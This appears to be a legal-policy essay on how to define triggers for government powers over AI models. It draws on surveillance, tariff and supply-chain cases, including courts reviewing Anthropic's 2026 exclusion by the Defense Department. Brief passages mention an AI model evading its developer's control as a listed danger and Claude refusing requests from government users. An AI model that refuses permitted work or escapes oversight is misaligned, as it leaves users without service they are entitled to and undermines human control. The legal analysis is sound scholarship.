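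The two legislatures also attached their definitions to very different powers. California uses its narrow definition for reports, published safety plans and whistleblower protection, and no California official can halt a model under SB 53. The EU uses its broad definition to require risk reduction, backed by large fines, and the Commission can request a model's withdrawal without even finding that the definition is met. It would make more sense to use the narrow definition for the stronger powers and the broad one for the weaker, because a mistaken recall can ruin a company, whereas a mistaken demand for a report wastes some staff time.

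### What "safety" has come to cover

If a drafter tries to avoid these difficulties by giving an agency power over "unsafe" models without defining the word, its meaning may widen over time. Fearnley and Habli (2025) give reasons to expect this in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued that words for harm widen in two directions. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It spread vertically to single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to adults at work and people online.

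Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, where a system is usually considered safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software and the erosion of democracy, and existential risk. It has also expanded vertically, from injury and severe trauma to low mood, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots. They cite, for example, the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which counted biased outputs and a system's influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties".

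Fearnley and Habli selected papers and policy documents and didn't count how people use the word "safety", so their evidence can't show how far its typical meaning has moved. The baseline is also debatable. Human extinction is arguably death, the oldest safety concern, on the largest scale, but they treat existential risk as new because it also covers the loss of human agency and of control over the future.

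They don't condemn the widening, because AI systems can do things that older machines could not, and a broad concept encourages people to look for harms they would otherwise miss. But they also report the philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that an international declaration on AI safety had stretched the word "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the result to asking the US workplace safety regulator to prevent discrimination and layoffs as well.

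An official who wants to repurpose a power can use the breadth of the term "AI safety". American courts usually give a statutory word the meaning it had when the legislature enacted it. This keeps later changes in usage from broadening an old statute, but it doesn't narrow a new statute whose terms are already broad. A judge who looked up how experts used "AI safety" in 2026 would find respectable authority for applying it to bias, misinformation and hurt feelings.

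A closed list of harms stops horizontal creep, and a severity threshold stops vertical creep. California's definition has both. Even its loss-of-control pathway, which Fearnley and Habli would class as horizontal creep, counts only if it could lead to deaths, injuries or property damage. A legislature that also wants to address biased models or unhealthy attachment to chatbots can give an agency a separate, milder power with its own trigger, without letting it halt a release on those grounds.

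### The phone records that were all "relevant"

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the government obtain a secret court order for "any tangible things", such as business records. From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation" into terrorism or espionage. That looks like a normal limit, because prosecutors and litigants use the same word when they ask for documents.

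Under orders that began that same year, the National Security Agency (NSA) used the section to collect data on Americans' phone calls in bulk. The data covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Midpage's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015) records that the secret court repeatedly renewed the orders and that the public learned of them only from leaks in 2013.

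The government admitted that most of the records had nothing to do with terrorism. It argued that analysts who found a suspicious number would need to trace its past contacts, and could do so only if they already had everyone's records. Because any record might matter later, it said, all of them were relevant.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), three judges of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, unanimously rejected that reading as "unprecedented and unwarranted", as quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group. The government had compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can also be very broad. The judges replied that every earlier example was limited by the facts of an investigation or to a set period, according to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*. The NSA's orders required records on an "ongoing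 daily basis" indefinitely, and the records did not have to relate to any particular facts.

In a passage quoted by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that had brought the case, the judges wrote that the government's reading would also let it collect everyone's financial, medical and email metadata, meaning data about those records and messages rather than their contents. Drafters can test a trigger in the same way. If the broadest reading of a word would permit something the legislature plainly never intended, the word needs a definition.

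By the time the challengers won, the programme had run for about nine years. The judges did not order it to stop, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement. In earlier secret court proceedings, only the government had argued what "relevant" meant.

Congress kept the word "relevant" in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 but also required the government to base each request on a "specific selection term". There was a long fight over how broadly to define that term. A version that the House of Representatives passed in 2014 defined it as a discrete term "such as" one identifying a person, entity, account, address or device. The surveillance blog emptywheel objected that this was too broad, and the words "such as" do leave the list open-ended. A Senate version tightened the wording, but emptywheel's *Leahy USA Freedom's Bulky Corporate Persons* (2014) pointed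 out that a "person" in surveillance law can be a company, so a request naming a company might reach the records of all its customers.

For continuing orders for call records, Congress finally chose a closed definition. The term had to identify "an individual, account, or personal device", and "individual" excluded companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, notes that the government also had to show reasonable, articulable suspicion linking the term to a foreign power, or its agent, engaged in international terrorism. In practice, the NSA used identifiers such as phone numbers.

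This trigger was much harder to stretch, and it ended the collection of everyone's records. But it restricted only where a search could start. The Act also let the NSA obtain the records of people in contact with the target, and of those people's contacts. In 2017 the agency received more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering about 40 targets. An AI statute could fail in the same way if it required a strong reason to inspect one model and then let inspectors copy the records of every customer who had used it.

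### Tariffs under an emergency law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has a demanding trigger on paper. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and must declare a national emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and became the first president to use the Act to impose tariffs, which he put on imports from almost every country. His order described the trade deficits as "large and persistent", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the threat be unusual.

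On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Court based its decision on the Act's list of what a president may do after declaring an emergency, and did not decide whether a trade deficit is an unusual threat. The list has nine verbs, including "investigate", "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and the government argued that a tariff is a way to regulate imports.

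The majority answered that "regulate" does not normally include taxing, and that the government could not name another statute in which it does. It also interpreted the word in light of the eight other verbs in the list, which let a president sanction foreigners or control trade but not raise revenue. The words "or otherwise" in IEEPA apply to the means by which the president takes the listed actions ("instructions, licenses, or otherwise") and do not add actions to the list.

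Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought that tariffs were an ordinary way of controlling imports and that "regulate" plainly covered them. The six justices in the majority disagreed about method. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that three of them relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly to delegate a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. An AI developer can't count on the doctrine in a dispute about a single model, but it can use the argument from neighbouring words. If a statute lets an agency "test, delay or suspend" a release, an official will struggle to read it as allowing the agency to charge a fee or demand changes to a model's opinions.

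The ruling left IEEPA's trigger as weak as before. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's declaration of an emergency. Ilya Somin, a lawyer for some of the challengers, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026) that the justices avoided deciding how far judges should defer to such a declaration.

On the day of the ruling, Trump imposed a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 does mention import surcharges, but it limits them to 15% and 150 days. Its trigger is also narrower and includes "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The government had already told an appeals court that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to its concerns, because trade deficits are "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits.

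In May the US Court of International Trade held the government to that distinction. Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues (2026), in *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*, report that two of the three judges read the phrase as Congress would have understood it in 1974, to mean three specific measures of a country's international payments. The president's proclamation had cited trade deficits and other figures instead. The law firm Thompson Coburn contrasts this case, in which the judges examined the president's grounds for acting, with the IEEPA litigation, which was about whether the statute allowed tariffs at all.

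A precise technical term had thus constrained a president where "unusual and extraordinary" had not. The dissenting judge saw nothing in the text limiting the term to the three measures, and the government no longer publishes any of them. An AI trigger that depended on a named test would have the same weakness once laboratories stopped running it.

The practical effect was small. The judges gave relief to only three importers, and the government appealed. By the time the Section 122 tariffs expired on 24 July, officials had a replacement under Section 301 of the same Act, which applies to unfair trade practices and sets no 150-day limit. The new tariffs covered 60 trading partners and about 99.4% of US imports, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). Importers did gain from the Supreme Court's decision. *Trump administration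 races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that the government had to refund the IEEPA tariffs, and that monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April.

### One power, drafted twice

Suppose a legislature wants to let the government halt the release of a dangerous model. A minister in a hurry might propose this:

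> The Minister may suspend the release of an AI model if the Minister considers that the model or its developer may harm public safety, national security or other important public interests.

A more careful drafter, borrowing from California, might write:

> (1) The Agency may suspend the release of a frontier model for up to 14 days if its technical panel finds in writing, from tests that the panel describes, that release would materially increase the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident, because the model:
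>
> (a) gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
>
> (b) carries out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision; or
>
> (c) evades its developer's control.
>
> (2) The panel must disregard information that people can readily find without an AI model.
>
> (3) The Agency must first give the developer 72 hours to reduce the risk, unless the developer refuses to delay the release for that long.
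>
> (4) In any challenge, the court decides for itself whether the evidence supports the finding.

Suppose a model gives real help with a biological weapon. In tests, volunteers with no laboratory training use it to plan steps in growing a pathogen that other volunteers with only a search engine cannot work out. Under the loose version, the minister suspends the release that afternoon. Under the close version, the panel writes its finding and the developer has three days to add a safeguard. If the safeguard works, there is no suspension, and if it fails, the agency can act. The panel could not honestly have made its finding if the drafter had written "would probably kill" instead of "materially increase the risk".

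The second model tells anyone who asks that the government's new defence plan is a waste of money. The minister considers that this weakens public support for the armed forces, and so may harm national security. Under the loose version, that opinion is enough for the minister to use the power. Under the close version, the minister can't use it, because criticism is not one of the three listed dangers. Without the list, the threshold of 50 people would not have been enough to prevent its use, because a determined official could predict that angry citizens would riot.

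In the third case the model is harmless, but its developer has refused a contract to supply the army. The loose version covers "its developer" and "other important public interests", so the minister can present the refusal as a danger to the country. (The definitions of "supply chain risk" in American procurement law raised a similar problem in 2026.) The close version does not cover the refusal, because it is not something the model does and no test of the model could reveal it.

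The close version still lets an official treat companies unequally, because a trigger limits only when the official can act. Suppose the company's model *does* give some help with a weapon, and so do four rival models that the agency has left alone. The finding against the company would be true, and the suspension would be within the agency's powers. To challenge the unequal treatment, the company would need the but-for test and evidence about the four rival models.

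The last model poses a danger that nobody listed. Thousands of firms use copies of it to buy electricity, and simulations show that on a very cold evening the copies would react to prices the same way and bring down the grid. Hospitals would lose power and more than 50 people would probably die. The model has not helped with a weapon or attacked a computer, and every copy is doing what its user wants. The minister with the loose version can stop the release, while the agency with the close version can only warn the public and ask the developer to wait.

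The legislature could deal with this by adding a fourth item for any other way of causing harm on the same scale, if the panel demonstrates it in tests. It might limit such a suspension to seven days and forbid the agency to repeat it unless the legislature adds the danger to the list. This is an "or otherwise" clause, but the official would still have to meet the requirements on severity, evidence and who makes the finding. The clause would cover the blackout and still exclude the refused contract. The model that criticises the defence plan would be a little less protected from suspension, because a compliant panel could now devise a test of whether its answers cause riots.

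## Two supply-chain laws tested on one AI company in 2026

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both decisions. A federal court in California struck one down in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

Congress wrote both statutes to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. Although it did not write them to protect the public from AI, they have the same parts as an AI safety power: a defined risk, a required finding and a severe measure against a supplier. Their definitions of the risk differ by only a few words, and the Department applied both to one company in the same week for largely the same reasons. The dispute is therefore close to an experiment on statutory wording, but a flawed one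 because the judges and procedures also differed.

### The refused contract term

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

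In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He made similar arguments in an essay and a newspaper interview.

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

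Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

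### Two definitions a few words apart

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the Department's national security systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology that federal agencies buy.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
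| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Before the finding, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |

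Both definitions are open-ended, because each list of acts ends with "or otherwise" and a general verb, which is "subvert" in one statute and "manipulate" in the other. Both disputes were largely about what that verb means. "Subvert" implies hostility, but "manipulate" is ambiguous, since a person can manipulate a witness or a lever. Both statutes also list "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" before the general verb, and those terms do suggest hostility.

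### California: no adversary, no sabotage

Judge Rita Lin decided the case under section 3252 on 27 August. In his memo, Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the statutory definition. Judge Lin disagreed, reading the definition as covering covert acts or hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The statute's history supported her reading. A 2010 Senate report described the danger as counterfeit or malicious code, and the Department's own 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

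The government also argued that Anthropic's behaviour showed it might later commit sabotage. The main risk described in the memo was that the company would disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. Each new version has to pass testing by the Department and outside cloud companies. The government then stopped relying on remote interference and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

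Lin pointed out that many defence software suppliers could try that. Only Anthropic had questioned the Department's plans and publicly explained why it refused the new term. She reasoned that if distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough to justify a designation, the limits in section 3252 would be meaningless. She accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, but held that the designation failed even with "maximum deference", because nobody had given a reason to expect a covert attack.

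Her criticism of the required findings matters just as much to drafters. Hegseth had stated, in almost the words of the statute, that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed neither.

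The Department could have taken an obvious, milder measure and used ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor to other companies. That is a reasonable concern, but Lin noted that the memo never mentioned it and that existing rules already restrict some subcontracts.

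The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The Department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering, and he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved AI risk assessments to his office, but he did not say that the Department had changed the regulation. The government called its procedural errors harmless, but Lin could not rule out that a proper assessment would have changed Hegseth's mind.

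### Retaliation and the missing hearing

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. She applied a burden shift like the one in the Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy* decision. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the retaliation, the burden of proof moved to the government.

Anthropic drew much of its evidence from Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that the Department would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. It also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech.

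Lin tested the first argument against the Department's conduct. The Department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also conceded that it would fear secret tampering whatever its contractual rights were, so signing the new term would not have removed the supposed danger. She thought the continued negotiations showed that officials were publicly punishing Anthropic while privately trying to make a deal.

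On the Fifth Amendment claim, Lin held that the government must normally give a domestic company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before it labels the company a security risk and bars it from contracts. A real emergency can justify acting first, but the government had not shown one. An earlier exchange would have let Anthropic correct the claim that it could switch Claude off remotely.

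Lin also found signs of pretext, citing the 2019 census case. Michael had prepared the factual basis one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. She ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. The Department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

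### Washington: what Anthropic does, not why

The challenge under section 4713 went straight to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as that statute requires. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Department gets vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

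On 25 September, the same three judges ruled two to one for the Department in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their reasoning on the definition. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court and strongly criticises the result.

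Anthropic argued that section 4713 was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and so required ill intent. The majority found no such requirement in the listed verbs, and held that the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can manipulate the product to deny some of its functions, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

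They then explained why the facts met that definition. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values that it calls a constitution. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority thought that national security judgments called for "more deference" to the Department, and concluded that the Department had "ample support" for the exclusion.

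This reasoning is stronger than its critics tend to admit. A commander whose software refuses a task in the middle of an operation is in the same danger whether an enemy or a conscientious engineer built in the refusal. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. It also wants decisions about war to stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

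On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It also found no due process violation, because the Department promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest them.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

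Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the definition alone. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes her as saying at the May hearing, "For the life of me, I don’t see any evidence of maliciousness". According to CCIA, in her dissent she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the statute's history, and reached the opposite result. She read section 4713 as aimed at "nefarious actors" and at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

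She also argued that if motive is irrelevant, as the majority read the law, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Many software licences restrict what the customer may do, so the definition could cover many ordinary suppliers, and the Department could then choose which of them to exclude.

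On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

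The court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Neither court reviewed the June 2026 export order, which rested on other laws.

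### How much did the wording matter?

The statutes' different wording clearly helped the government in Washington. An American company that bargained openly over a contract is hard to call "an adversary", and the word "subvert" makes the government's case harder still. The statute at issue in Washington instead covers "any person", which removes the first obstacle, and uses "manipulate", which lowers the second. When Anthropic cited its California victory, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the two decisions were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

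The wording also affected which facts mattered. Both courts had evidence that Claude sometimes refused requests from government users. Lin described one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there seems to have suspected malice. An episode like this proves nothing under a definition limited to hostile acts, but refusals are close to conclusive if "manipulate" requires no motive.

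But the D.C. Circuit could have read section 4713 differently. Henderson applied the same text to the same record, under the same rules of review, and reached the opposite conclusion. The majority could have interpreted "manipulate" in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously", much as the Supreme Court interpreted "regulate" in light of the words around it in the tariff case.

The statutory definitions explain even less of the courts' disagreement about the Constitution, since the same First and Fifth Amendments apply in both courts. They disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's ban, Hegseth's attempted boycott and the formal designation, and the first two were full of insults about Anthropic's politics. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain.

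The courts also described the speech differently. Lin included Amodei's public criticism of the Department's position during the negotiations. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected a link between the punishment and Anthropic's support for regulation. That link is easier to reject, because the company had supported regulation for years while the Department kept buying Claude. A judge's choice of which speech to compare with the punishment can decide the result of a but-for test before anyone looks at the evidence.

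Deference probably accounts for much of the rest. Both courts said they owed it, but they required different things of the Department. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted uncertainty about how Claude would perform as a reason in itself. They also viewed the dispute over the overseas operation differently. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, that the company did nothing to stop it, and that Amodei told the Department he had no objection. The majority saw a dispute that had left the military in doubt.

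Four judges are too few to separate the effect of their political outlook from that of the statutes they were reading. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, which fits a political explanation. That explanation works less well for Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee who joined the order against Anthropic in April but voted for the company in September.

On balance, the wording of section 4713 gave the government a workable argument that section 3252 did not, and a deferential court accepted it. A narrower verb would have made the majority's opinion much harder to justify. Even the word "adversary" does not fully protect a supplier. Michael had already called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memo, and a court that deferred to that description could have upheld the designation under either statute.

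The majority's phrase "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" also complicates the usual advice to draft around conduct instead of motive. That advice concerns the official's motive. Requiring a bad motive from the supplier narrows the power by making the government's task harder, so the majority broadened the power when it found no such requirement in section 4713.

A drafter could settle the point by adding an exclusion like those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It could read, "A supplier does not pose a supply chain risk by openly proposing, refusing or enforcing a contract term." With that wording in the statute, Anthropic would have had a strong case whatever "manipulate" means. The military could still use its ordinary purchasing powers to drop a supplier whose terms it disliked, which answers much of AFPI's concern. It could use the supply-chain statute only if it had other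 evidence of danger.

### Safeguards that worked and safeguards on paper

None of the safeguards in either statute stopped Hegseth in March. He made the required findings and informed Congress, and the exclusions took effect at once. The safeguards in section 3252 had no effect until Judge Lin compared them with the file. She issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 23 days after the formal determination.

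The most effective limit in California was the scope of section 3252, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier only from national security systems. The government hardly contested this limit. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. They also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Even under a general licence, a contractor could use Claude to write software for a national security system without breaching the designation.

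Those concessions were worth a lot of money. Before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Yet Hegseth never withdrew his announcement, and government lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it. A limit on scope does little to reassure customers if the official publicly claims a much wider power and leaves them to work out the law.

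The rule about who assesses the risk helped because it named an official, so Lin could easily check that the wrong under secretary had signed the memo. A rule requiring assessment by "an appropriate official" would have let Michael assess a company he was bargaining with. The duty to explain the rejected alternatives to Congress was useful for a similar reason, since it was easy to see that the explanation was missing from the six letters. But the duty failed as a political check, because the committees that received the letters did not ask for the missing explanation.

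Both statutes use the same words to require a finding about less intrusive measures, and this was the safeguard that officials most plainly recited without effect. An official can copy the required sentence into an order without anyone having thought about it. In California, the requirement became a ground for striking down the designation, but only because the statute also required reasons and Lin insisted on seeing them. In Washington, the Department's exclusion survived with its finding intact.

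Drafters can make this finding harder to fake by requiring the official to list each milder measure considered, name the person who considered it and give a reason for rejecting it. For Anthropic, the list might have included ending the contract, keeping Claude off weapons systems and testing every new version for hidden changes. The statute could also provide that an order without such a list has no effect. Officials might still give poor reasons, but a court could examine them.

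The right to be heard in advance gave Anthropic the least protection in Washington. Section 4713 normally guarantees a supplier notice and a chance to respond before the agency decides, but an agency head can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth acted before giving Anthropic either, and the company learned of the decision by email on 4 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Within days, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

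A 180-day deadline is hard to reconcile with an emergency that left no time for a letter. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic made a similar point in its emergency motion. The Department was barring other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Replacing software already part of military systems takes time even when the danger is real, which partly answers the objection but does not explain why the government could not have given the company a week to respond.

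Anthropic could contest the exclusion afterwards by requesting reconsideration. It received the Department's decision on that request on 4 June, three months after the original notice and sixteen days after the D.C. Circuit heard oral argument. By then the Department was defending the exclusion in two courts, which gave it little reason to admit a mistake.

An AI safety statute will probably need an emergency exception too, since a regulator can't always wait for a developer's comments before halting a dangerous release. The exception in section 4713 has no fixed time limit; the agency must hear the supplier "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency. A tighter version could require the official to state in writing what harm would occur during a short notice period, which would be hard to do if officials planned to leave the product in use for six months. It could also end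 the order automatically unless the agency heard the developer and made a new decision within, say, ten days.

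## Bans on reusing or sharing information

A closed trigger limits when an official may demand a developer's files, but not what happens to the files afterwards. To control that, a legislature needs a ban on reuse, also called a use restriction. A use restriction makes any use unlawful unless it is on a list of permitted uses, whereas the GDPR's compatibility test has an official weigh several factors.

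### The parts of a strong ban

In the earlier example, a safety inspector has a month of chat logs, and the police want to know who organised a strike. The police could get the logs in several ways, and a strong ban has a provision against each.

The statute should prohibit disclosure by default. If it only lists agencies that may not have the logs, the police can ask an unlisted agency to get them.

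The exceptions need to form a closed list, and each should name the recipient, the permitted use and what the recipient must show. An exception for "other appropriate agencies" would let the inspector send the logs to the police, who could easily qualify.

A rule of inadmissibility keeps the information out of court. Without it, prosecutors might use the logs against the strikers even if the inspector broke the law by handing them over. Ideally the rule also covers leads, because police who have read the chat logs know whom to follow. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the CJEU held that national authorities could not use as evidence information the Commission had collected for its own competition cases. But it said they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could take the information into account when deciding whether to open an investigation.

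Criminal penalties for officials matter because a minister may pressure an inspector to break the ban. Most people will give in if refusing can end their career and doing so carries no risk. The threat of prison gives the inspector a reason to refuse that the minister can't easily argue with.

Requiring the agency to delete the logs after the safety check protects the strikers even if the law changes. The legislature can repeal the rest of the ban, and a later government can then use any information the agency still has.

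The ban also has to override other laws. Police, courts and tax authorities usually have general powers to demand documents, sometimes including documents held by other agencies. Unless the ban overrides those powers, the police can use the code of criminal procedure to order the inspector to hand over the logs.

### Tax records and deportation

American tax secrecy has most of these parts, and in 2025 the government put it under heavy pressure. Until the 1970s, the executive branch decided who could see tax records. Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after Watergate and the Nixon White House's attempts to harass people on its "enemies list". According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a Senate committee wanted tax information to have essentially the same privacy as papers people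 keep at home.

Section 6103 makes tax returns and related information confidential unless the tax code authorises disclosure. The exceptions take up thirteen lettered subsections and cover terrorism, fugitives and court proceedings, among other things.

For ordinary crimes, investigators generally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer has filed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A written request from the head of the agency is enough for other information, which Congress defined to include names and addresses. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law involved and the specific reason the information is relevant. The IRS may then disclose the information only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case, and solely for that case.

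The IRS used to treat requests for only an address as invalid, because a request must already contain an address. In February 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for addresses, Social Security numbers and details of relatives for about 700,000 people with deportation orders. The IRS refused. In April the two agencies signed an agreement that let ICE request the addresses of people under criminal investigation, mainly for failing to leave the country within 90 days of a removal order.

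In June ICE asked the IRS for data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million. An ICE official told the IRS that the main goal was to "enrich" ICE's data, and the IRS refused again. Within a week ICE made a new request for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS official in charge of the legal review told staff to send nothing until he approved it. Treasury officials then sent the staff to a different official, who approved the request the same day.

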